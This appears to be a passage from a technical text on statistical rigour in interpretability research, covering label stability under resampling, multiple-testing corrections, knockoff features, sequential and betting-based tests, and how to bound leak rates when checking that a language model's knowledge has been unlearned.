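To measure how stable a label is, Yan and colleagues repeat the search on $K=100$ resamples of the dataset, each as large as the original. They then build a set $S$ of plausible concepts, starting with the concept that wins the search most often and adding the next most frequent winners until the set accounts for at least $t=95$ of the 100 wins.

They applied this procedure to two labelling methods. NetDissect matches neurons to concepts by their overlap with regions that people labelled. CLIP-Dissect instead uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to judge which concepts an image shows. The table gives averages over neurons for three image models.

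| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect: share of resamples won by the top concept | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| NetDissect: share of resamples won by the top concept | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of resamples | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| NetDissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of resamples | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

NetDissect is the more stable method on two of the models but by far the less stable one on ConvNeXt, so its stability on one network is a poor predictor of its stability on another. With a share of 27.8 percent, repeating the search will often produce a different label. A low share can also be a smaller problem, when the winning labels are near-synonyms.

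Resampling takes little compute because the images only have to go through the models once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added about 30 percent to the running time.

### Checking the coverage guarantee

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that $S$ contains the right concept $c^*$. They assume that $c^*$ is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by at least $\Delta$. Each search then picks a wrong concept with probability at most $p$, which depends on $\Delta$, the number of samples and the length of the list.

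The paper prints the bound in two versions that contradict each other. If $k$ is the number of resamples won by concepts in $S$, the main text has

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1}\binom Ki p^i(1-p)^{K-i}$$

and the appendix has the same sum with $p$ and $1-p$ exchanged. So we have to derive it again.

If $c^*$ is missing from $S$, all its wins are among the resamples that $S$ doesn't account for. There are at most $K-t$ of these, so at least $t$ resamples must have picked a wrong concept. If the resamples are independent, this gives

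$$P(c^*\in S)\ge\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\binom Ki p^i(1-p)^{K-i}$$

which is the probability of fewer than $t$ wrong picks. Here is what the three formulas give for $K=100$ and $t=k=95$.

| Error rate of a single search, $p$ | Main text | Appendix | Derived here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.4% | 94% |
| 99% | 0% | 99.7% | 0.05% |

The appendix version is wrong because it implies near-certain coverage when almost every search fails. One step uses the probability of at most a certain number of correct searches, but it should use the probability of at least that number. The guarantee in the main text is true for these settings but far too low. If all 100 resamples agreed, $k$ would be 100, the sum would have no terms and the guarantee would be zero.

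### When one dataset misleads every resample

The derived bound depends on the resamples being independent, but they all come from the same dataset. With independent resamples, $S$ would contain the right concept with a probability of 94 percent, even if each search were wrong 90 percent of the time. The derivation above and the analysis below are not from Yan and colleagues.

Suppose one dataset in ten is unrepresentative by chance, so that nearly every resample of it leads to the same wrong concept, while resamples of the other nine always lead to the right one. A single search is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the formula gives a coverage of practically 100 percent. The true coverage is 90 percent, because the 100 searches succeed or fail together. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 100 would leave it at 90 percent.

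A weaker guarantee doesn't require independence. The expected number of wrong searches is at most $Kp$, however the searches are related. A count with that average reaches $t$ with probability at most $Kp/t$, so

$$P(c^*\in S)\ge1-\frac{Kp}{t}$$

For $p=0.1$, this gives 89.5 percent, close to the 90 percent in the example.

The error rate $p$ also has to be the rate for a resample, but Yan and colleagues derive it for a fresh dataset. A resample differs at random from the dataset, which itself differs at random from the population, so an average computed from a resample has about twice the variance. It is roughly as accurate as an average from a fresh dataset half the size. Even with fresh data, guaranteeing $p=0.1$ with 1,000 concepts takes 7,923 texts if the right concept leads by 5 points of accuracy, and about 198,000 if it leads by 1 point. The lead may be even smaller if the list includes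 near-synonyms.

Resampling is unlikely to reveal that the source of the samples is biased. With BERT's neuron 221 and the Quora questions, for example, nearly every resample would probably produce the same label, so $S$ would contain one concept and the label would look stable. A low share of wins is therefore a good reason to distrust a label, but a high share shows only that the label doesn't depend on which samples we drew from that source.

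### Testing every feature

Researchers also search in the other direction, starting with a label and looking for features that correlate with it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the small language model GPT-2 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then tested all 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder for a difference in average activation between the failures and the successes.

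At a threshold of 0.05, about 1,230 of 24,576 unrelated features would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive to at most 5 percent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Holm's version, which compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$ for $m$ tests, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer features. In their study, 146 features passed Holm's test.

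The feature with the largest difference was 17,491, whose automated description is about cryptographic keys. It was barely active except on the 45 sentences in which somebody hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. When the researchers left out the sentences with keys, only 5 features passed. The correction had worked as intended, since the original associations were not due to chance, but it doesn't distinguish a feature that follows failure from one that follows a word that happens to occur in most of the failures.

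Which feature came first was partly luck. The next two had nearly the same effect size (2.90 and 2.89 standard deviations, compared with 2.93), and when the researchers generated five sets of sentences with different random seeds, feature 17,491 came first in only one. In every set, the model failed at least 75 percent of the sentences with keys. Deleting the feature didn't help, as the model went from getting three of the original 45 sentences right to getting two.

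### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni and Holm are strict because they guard against even a single false positive. In a search for promising features, a few may be acceptable if most of the features we keep are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the features kept:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{all discoveries}}\right]$$

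with the fraction set to zero if we keep nothing. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes as much less conservative than Bonferroni. We sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $qk/m$, and keep the first $k$ features. This works because a threshold of $u$ lets through at most about $mu$ false positives. If we keep $k$ features and $mu$ is no more than $qk$, about a share $q$ of them will be false. The standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation.

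For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 features track medical advice, and a test at the 0.05 threshold detects each of those 100 with 80 percent power. These are the approximate average results, assuming normally distributed test statistics.

| Rule | Real features found | False positives | Real, with twice the samples | False, with twice the samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 98 | 495 |
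| Benjamini-Hochberg, $q=0.1$ | 18 | 2 | 73 | 8 |
| Bonferroni | 4 | Almost none | 27 | Almost none |

Without a correction for multiple testing, 86 percent of the features found are false positives. Doubling the samples barely changes that, because unrelated features pass the test 5 percent of the time however many texts we use. More samples help real features pass the stricter threshold that a correction sets.

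### Decoy features

Features of a sparse autoencoder are often correlated, so many can be associated with a label only because they occur alongside another feature that predicts it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a method designed for this problem. For each feature, the method creates a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no information about the label beyond what the real features contain. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label clearly better than its decoy.

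Enkhbayar looked for features related to sentiment in the small language model Pythia-70M.

1. Run 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model and record the 32,768 autoencoder features of one layer.
2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation.
3. Create 512 decoys and train a single logistic regression on all 1,024 columns, with regularisation that sets many weights to zero.
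4. For each feature, compute $W$, the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
5. Keep the features with $W$ above a threshold.

If a feature carries no information of its own, swapping it with its decoy should make no difference, so $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W\le-\tau$ therefore estimates how many useless features have $W\ge\tau$. The method picks the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which

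$$\frac{1+\text{number with }W\le-\tau}{\text{number with }W\ge\tau}\le q$$

With a target false discovery rate of $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee requires decoys that are statistically interchangeable with the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with matching averages and correlations. But autoencoder features are zero most of the time and, in the usual designs, never negative. The third-ranked feature was active on only 5 percent of sentences, while a normally distributed decoy is almost never zero, so swapping the two would be easy to notice. The 10 percent rate is therefore a target that depends on an assumption the data don't meet, and the true rate could be higher. The paper says in one place that the method doesn't assume normality, but its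 abstract mentions the normal approximation.

Even with perfect decoys, the guarantee would limit only the average share of false features over many repetitions. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10 percent of these 129 features are false, but the guarantee wouldn't support that claim. Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75 percent of the features examined don't carry task-relevant signal. But a feature that carries signal can still fail the test, either because the test lacks power or because another feature carries the same information.

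Some of the evidence Enkhbayar gives for a strong signal is an example of the winner's inflated score. The average $W$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rejected ones, but a large gap is inevitable because the method selected them for having a high $W$. The 77.4 percent accuracy was measured on the training data, and all the results come from one random seed, so we don't know how many of the 129 features would pass with new decoys. Choosing the 512 most active features beforehand doesn't inflate the scores, because that step doesn't use the labels, but it can miss rare features that matter.

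### Searching on one set and confirming on another

The simplest remedy is to search on one set of samples, write down the best-scoring concept or neuron and the threshold, and score it again on a second set. The second score isn't inflated, because the luck that raised the first score doesn't carry over to new samples. In the example at the start, the concept that seemed 61 percent accurate would average 50 percent on new texts.

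Confirming candidates on a second set of texts also doesn't require many more samples. It takes 738 texts to confirm one candidate to within 5 points, and 1,060 to confirm five. We could split the 2,120 texts that the union bound requires for 1,000 concepts, using 1,382 for the search and 738 for the confirmation. The search would be slightly less likely to find the best concept, but the winner's score would have the same guarantee. We could also search in ways that the union bound can't easily account for, such as reading the top texts and inventing a new concept. If the candidate fails and we pick another after looking at the second set, that set has become part of the search and we need a third.

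No step of the search can use the second set. Moghadasi and Ghaderi predicted failures from the 100 features with the largest effects and reported an AUROC of 0.927 from cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the sentences after training on the other four. They appear to have ranked the features on all 300 sentences first. If so, they used the test sentences to choose the features, and the score is too high by an unknown amount. Even if all 24,576 features were pure noise, the same steps would give an AUROC far above 0.5. Their classifier that used all 768 raw activations scored 0.929 and doesn't have this problem.

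A random split also leaves confounds in place. Feature 17,491 would probably pass a confirmation test on new sentences from the same generator, because about an eighth of them would again mention keys. The second set should therefore come from other sources or separate the likely confound from the concept, for example by including sentences about keys that the model gets right. Ji and colleagues similarly test their proposed concepts on generated images, because a concept based only on the original images may reflect that collection's biases.

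A claim that the model uses a feature has to be tested with an intervention on the second set. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, then changed those features on another 1,755 prompts and measured the effects. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", deleting the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

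Guo and colleagues' results across four combinations of model and autoencoder are better evidence. They tried to predict whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Among deletions that had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients were right 91 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 35 percent for predictions from a linear probe. Features selected by gradient also had larger average effects on the second set of prompts than features selected by correlation. So a researcher choosing a feature to delete should rank the candidates by gradient, then delete the top-ranked one on new prompts to confirm the effect.

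## When to stop sampling, and when to conclude that a concept is absent

Suppose a researcher tests the medical-advice direction on 50 texts and keeps adding 50 more until the result is significant. They are choosing the best of several results, just like someone who tests several neurons and reports the best one.

### Stopping at the first significant result

Suppose the direction has nothing to do with medical advice. After each batch of texts, the researcher computes a p-value from all the texts so far and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05.

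| Number of looks at the data | Probability of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

These figures assume batches of equal size and a normally distributed test statistic. Five separate tests would produce at least one false positive 23 percent of the time. Five looks at one growing dataset produce one somewhat less often, because they share many of the same texts.

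If the researcher never gives up, the probability approaches 100 percent. The gap between the two groups, measured in standard errors, keeps drifting up and down as texts come in rather than settling at zero, and eventually it passes 1.96. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains that such a researcher is bound to reject a true null hypothesis in most common tests. It adds that the problem is hard to detect from the published data alone, because readers need to know how the researcher decided when to stop.

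One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of five looks a threshold of 0.01. But planning more looks makes the threshold for each one stricter, and the researcher can't add a sixth look later.

### Wald's test with two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every sample. It requires two specific hypotheses. We can use the ones from earlier, that the direction fires on 80 percent of advice texts if it represents the concept and on 20 percent if it doesn't. After each text, we update the likelihood ratio

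$$L_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{present})}{P(x_i\mid\text{absent})}$$

where $x_i$ is a hit or a miss. In the slightly cautious version that Ramdas and Wang describe, we declare the concept present when $L_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, declare it absent when $L_n$ falls to $\beta$, and otherwise take another text. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false "present" and $\beta$ that of a false "absent".

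With both error rates set at 1 percent, the boundaries are 100 and 0.01. A hit multiplies $L_n$ by 4 and a miss divides it by 4, so $L_n=4^d$, where $d$ is the number of hits minus the number of misses. Since $4^3=64$ is below 100 and $4^4=256$ is above it, sampling stops when hits and misses differ by four.

We can work out the exact error rate. Every sequence of results that ends in "present" has four more hits than misses, so it is 256 times as probable at a firing rate of 80 percent as at 20 percent. If $x$ is the probability of a correct "present", the probability of a false one is therefore $x/256$. By symmetry, this is also the probability of a false "absent", which is $1-x$. Solving $1-x=x/256$ gives $x=256/257$, so the test errs 1/257 of the time, or about 0.4 percent. This is below the permitted 1 percent because $L_n$ jumps from 64 to 256, past the boundary.

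If the true rate is 80 percent, each text raises $d$ by 0.6 on average, and $d$ ends at 3.97 on average. The test therefore takes an average of $3.97/0.6 = 6.6$ texts. A test with a fixed number of texts needs 13 to keep both error rates below 1 percent.

The results are less good if neither hypothesis is true.

| True firing rate | Verdict is "present" | Average number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.6% | 6.6 |
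| 70% | 97% | 9.3 |
| 60% | 84% | 13.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 16 |
| 40% | 16% | 13.4 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 6.6 |

If a direction's rate is 50 percent, the test is equally likely to accept either hypothesis. A direction could easily have this rate, for example if it fires on all formal advice and no casual advice, and the texts are half of each. The test takes longest in this case, and its verdict doesn't show that both hypotheses were wrong.

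We can choose closer hypotheses, such as 60 and 40 percent, to narrow the range in which the verdict is unreliable. We then sample until the numbers of hits and misses differ by 12. That takes 59 texts on average if one of the hypotheses is true, and 144 if the true rate is 50 percent. It may be better to set a maximum number of texts and report "undecided" if the test reaches it.

Ramdas and Wang simulated a similar problem, testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60 percent of the time, with error rates of 5 percent. The best test with a fixed number of flips needs 280. Wald's test needed about 138 on average when the coin was fair and 139 when it was biased. When the coin landed heads 55 percent of the time, Wald's test needed about 235 flips on average, and both tests rejected fairness about half the time. Wald proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer samples on average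 when one of the two hypotheses is true.

A stopping rule doesn't protect against confounds. The direction described earlier, which responds only to formality, fires on 74 percent of advice texts when nine in ten are formal. Using Wald's test, we would wrongly conclude in 98.5 percent of runs that it detects medical advice, after about eight texts.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

We can often predict the readout if the concept is absent, but not how strong it will be if the concept is present. Testing by betting requires only the first prediction. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes it as a game in which a statistician starts with 1 dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each dollar staked must return at most a dollar on average. The statistician reinvests everything after each round and rejects the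 null hypothesis if the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 dollars for an error rate $\alpha$ of 5 percent.

The error rate is at most $\alpha$ no matter when the statistician stops. Nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit, so the average capital at the end is at most 1 dollar. Suppose the statistician quits on reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars, which happens with probability $P$. These cases alone contribute at least $P/\alpha$ to the average, so $P/\alpha\le1$ and therefore $P\le\alpha$, which is Ville's inequality.

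An e-value is the payoff of such a bet, or more exactly any non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an example. If the direction fires on 20 percent of texts, a bet that pays 4 dollars for a hit and 25 cents for a miss returns $0.2\times4+0.8\times0.25=1$ dollar on average.

For a readout $x$ between 0 and 1 with an average of $\mu$ under the null hypothesis, we can use the bet

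$$1+\lambda(x-\mu)$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much we risk. We can choose a new $\lambda$ for every text, as long as we do so before seeing the text and the payoff can't become negative. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\lambda=3.75$, this is the bet above. If the true rate is 50 percent, hits and misses cancel and the capital goes nowhere. With $\lambda=1.875$, a hit multiplies the capital by 2.5 and a miss by 0.625. An equal number of each then raises the capital by about 25 percent per text, and it reaches 100 dollars after roughly 21 texts. A statistician who adjusts $\lambda$ to the results so far can therefore reject a rate of 20 percent without having guessed the true rate. The conclusion is also weaker than Wald's "present", since it says only that the rate isn't 20 percent.

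A second team can continue where the first stopped and multiply its capital by the first team's, even if it joined only because the first results looked promising. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. However, e-values usually require more extreme data than p-values to reach the same error rate. Chugg and colleagues also warn that a series of e-values, each valid at its own sample size, doesn't automatically let a team stop whenever it likes. It does if each new bet is fair given everything seen before.

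Related texts break this condition. If ten texts come from one template and the direction fires on all or none of them, a hit on the first text guarantees that the other nine bets win. We should place only one bet per template.

### Betting on which concepts matter to a classifier

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, used betting to test which concepts are important for an image classifier's output, such as its score for "dog". They worked with models like CLIP that represent images and words in the same space, so the amount of a concept in an image is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a word such as "tail". They tested three null hypotheses:

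- Across all images, the score is independent of the amount of the concept.
- Across all images, the score is independent of the concept once we know the amounts of the other concepts on a list. For example, "stick" may tell us nothing more about the score for "dog" if we already know "tail" and "paws".
- For one particular image, adding its amount of the concept to what we know about a few of its other concepts doesn't change the distribution of the score.

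To test the first hypothesis, they draw two images and swap their concept amounts, which breaks any link between amount and score. They then bet that the real pairs will look more related than the swapped ones, using a measure of relatedness learned from earlier images. If $\kappa_t$ is the payoff and $v_t$ the stake, both between −1 and 1, the capital is

$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t)$$

If the score and the concept are independent, the real and swapped pairs are interchangeable and $\kappa_t$ averages zero. Teneggi and Sulam reject independence when the capital reaches 20 dollars, and rank concepts by how quickly that happens. To control the false discovery rate over 20 concepts, they raise the threshold to 400 dollars for the first concept, 200 for the second, 133 for the third and so on.

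The tests were first checked on synthetic pictures of coloured digits, with a network trained to count them. The number of red threes was unrelated to the numbers of blue twos and purple sevens, and the test of the first hypothesis rejected it for these digits no more often than it should. The test of the second hypothesis needed more data. With 100 samples, it ranked blue twos above green fives, although only the green fives affected the number of red threes.

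One evaluation used eight models and ten animal species from a collection of 37,322 photographs. For each species, 20 attributes were tested, ten that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and the ten highest-ranked were treated as important. The F1 score was 0.65 for the first test and 0.57 for the second, compared with 0.53 for a simple linear model fitted to the concepts. But picking ten attributes at random would score 0.5 on average, since half were present. The two tests' rankings also agreed better between models than the linear model's did (0.50 and 0.46, against 0.36, on a scale from −1 to 1).

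The F1 score isn't an ideal measure here, because an attribute that an animal lacks can still matter. Stripes may lower a model's score for "polar bear", for example, and would then be important under these tests. Finding that a concept is important also doesn't show that the model uses it, because the tests change nothing inside the model. If most photographs of cows show grass, "grass" will be related to the score for "cow" even if the model doesn't use grass. The second test removes this problem only for confounds on the list.

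### Estimating a rate while sampling

Stopping early also distorts estimates of the hit rate. If the true rate is 80 percent, the first four samples will all be hits 41 percent of the time, and Wald's test will then stop with a measured rate of 100 percent. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for early stopping.

A confidence sequence does. It is a series of intervals, one after each sample, and with 95 percent probability all of them contain the true value, so we can stop whenever we like. To build one, we imagine a separate betting game against every possible hit rate $m$ and keep the rates against which the capital is still below 20 dollars. If each game spreads its first dollar evenly over all alternative rates, the capital against $m$ after $h$ hits in $n$ texts is

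$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom nh m^h(1-m)^{n-h}}$$

For 18 hits in 20, this gives an interval from 59 to 99.6 percent, compared with 70 to 97 percent for the Wilson interval. For 180 hits in 200, it gives 81 to 96 percent, compared with 85 to 93 percent. The intervals are wider because they have to remain valid no matter when sampling stops.

Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences to estimate a new language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. They use earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model will get right, and choose each next question so that the confidence interval should shrink as fast as possible. The interval shrinks more slowly when the predictions are wrong. It also shrinks more slowly when some questions are chosen very rarely, because the method's bets must then be small to remain valid. In their experiments, picking questions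 at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules, so random sampling with a confidence sequence is a sensible default for a concept test.

### What a failed detection shows

If the capital never reaches 20 dollars, the null hypothesis may still be false, because a small e-value isn't necessarily evidence for it, as Chugg and colleagues point out. For example, someone who never bets ends with exactly 1 dollar, however wrong the null hypothesis is.

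A non-significant p-value is likewise evidence that a concept is absent only to the extent that the test would have detected the concept if it were present. The earlier test with 20 pairs of texts detects a win rate of 70 percent only 42 percent of the time. If we start with a 50 percent chance that the direction has this win rate and otherwise assume it is no better than guessing, a non-significant result lowers that chance to 38 percent. With 49 pairs and a power of 80 percent, the chance would fall to about 17 percent.

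Those power figures assume that the test works as intended. A positive control checks this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the concept. If the test doesn't detect the concept there, failing to detect it in the model of interest is not evidence that it is absent. Teneggi and Sulam's synthetic data served this purpose for their second test. They tried two kernels, which are functions that measure similarity between samples. With the simpler linear kernel, the test never rejected the null hypothesis, however strong they made the dependence. With the other kernel, it rejected more quickly as the dependence grew. Someone who had used only the linear kernel on real images might have concluded that none of the concepts mattered.

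A good control should have the concept about as weakly as the model under test might. A probe that finds medical advice in a large model with an AUROC of 0.99 may still miss a faint trace in a small one. When no suitable model exists, we can plant a signal by shifting the stored activations of the advice texts slightly in one direction, then increase the shift until the test detects it. This shows how strong a linear signal has to be for the test to detect it, though the model could represent the concept in some other form. One successful control is little evidence of high power. By the rule for perfect records, even five detections in five independent controls support only the conclusion that power is above 55 percent.

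### Absent down to what strength

No finite test can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the tester decides beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter and concludes that the concept is absent only if the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Suppose we care about a gap of at least 10 points between the direction's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, and the direction fires on 52 of 100 advice texts and 50 of 100 other texts. The gap of 2 points isn't significant, but its 95 percent interval runs from −12 to 16 points, so a gap of 10 is still possible. If the rates were the same with 1,000 texts in each group, the interval would run from −2 to 6 points, and we could rule out a gap of 10. When the true gap is zero and both rates are near 50 percent, we need about 390 texts in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gap of 10 points, and about 1,570 for a gap of 5.

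This would show that one direction doesn't track the concept, but another direction still might. To claim that no linear probe can find the concept, we also need enough training texts. In the earlier simple model of a weak concept, a probe trained on 30 texts per group fell 12 points short of the best possible accuracy, and no number of test texts would reveal that gap.

Betting can support a claim of absence if we swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the effect has at least a given strength, and we bet against it. For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a model reveals a secret in at least 1 percent of its outputs. Betting everything on "no leak" multiplies the capital by $1/0.99$ for each clean output, so it reaches 20 dollars after 299 clean outputs, as in the rule for perfect records. But a single leak reduces the capital to zero. A more cautious bet multiplies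 the capital by $0.999/0.99$ for each clean output and by 0.1 for each leak. Reaching 20 dollars then takes 332 clean outputs if there are no leaks and 586 if there is one.

### Checking that knowledge has been removed

Developers use machine unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or a copyrighted book, from a trained model. They then have to show that the knowledge is gone. If the model still reveals it in 1 percent of outputs, a check of 100 outputs will miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent.

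Many evaluations use only one output per question, generated by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at every step. Deployed models usually choose partly at random. Suppose an edited model, when sampled, answers "Who are Harry Potter's best friends?" with "I don't know" 60 percent of the time and the right names 40 percent. Greedy decoding could then produce "I don't know" every time we repeat the question.

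Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose sampling many answers to each question and reporting an upper bound on how much the model leaks. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, they use the upper end of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. If no answer leaks, this gives the same limit as the rule for perfect records. With 1,024 clean answers and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 0.29 percent, which would still allow about 2,900 leaks in a million answers.

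Leaks can also be partial. In this case, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, such as its overlap with the true answer. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers with a score of at most $x$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the chance that the next answer scores above $x$ is at most

$$1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

for every $x$ at once. This flexibility is expensive. Even if none of 1,024 answers scores above $x$, the bound is 3.8 percent, and getting it down to 1 percent takes about 15,000 answers. A tester who decides beforehand what score counts as a leak can use the first bound and needs only 299.

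Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38 percent of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 percent. The actual leak rates for those questions may be below 10 percent, because an upper bound is also high when there are few samples. At 95 percent confidence, it exceeds 10 percent for any question with 28 or fewer answers, even if none of them leaks. The 38 percent figure therefore isn't enough to support their claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned or toxic information.

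Researchers sampled 1,024 answers to a question about a fictitious author whom a small model had been trained to forget. Unlearning methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different distributions of sampled scores. In a separate test on 100 harmful requests, three models' answers were more toxic on average when sampled than under greedy decoding.

These bounds apply to one question at a time. To claim that the leak rate is below 1 percent for each of 100 questions, with 95 percent confidence in all 100 claims together, we need 757 clean answers per question instead of 299. If one of the 100 questions always leaks and we test ten chosen at random, we will miss it 90 percent of the time, however many answers we draw per question. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only fixed inputs. Somebody trying to extract the knowledge will look for the wording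 that works best, so a random sample of ordinary questions can understate the risk.

The original model is a positive control for removal. If it answered only 30 of the 100 questions correctly before the edit, a wrong answer to any of the other 70 afterwards is not evidence that the edit worked. A model that was not trained on the books is also useful, because it shows how often guessing produces the keywords.

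A model may still store the removed knowledge even when its leak rate is very low. Scholten and colleagues' unlearning method trains the model to give less varied answers to questions about the removed topic, which reduces leaks from sampling but could leave the knowledge in the activations. They cite earlier attacks that recovered supposedly removed information from a model's internal states. Other research, including work from 2025, has found that a little further training can bring removed knowledge back. A stricter check would train the edited model on a few related texts, do the same with a model that never had the knowledge, and compare how quickly they learn the rest. If the edited model learns it much faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there.
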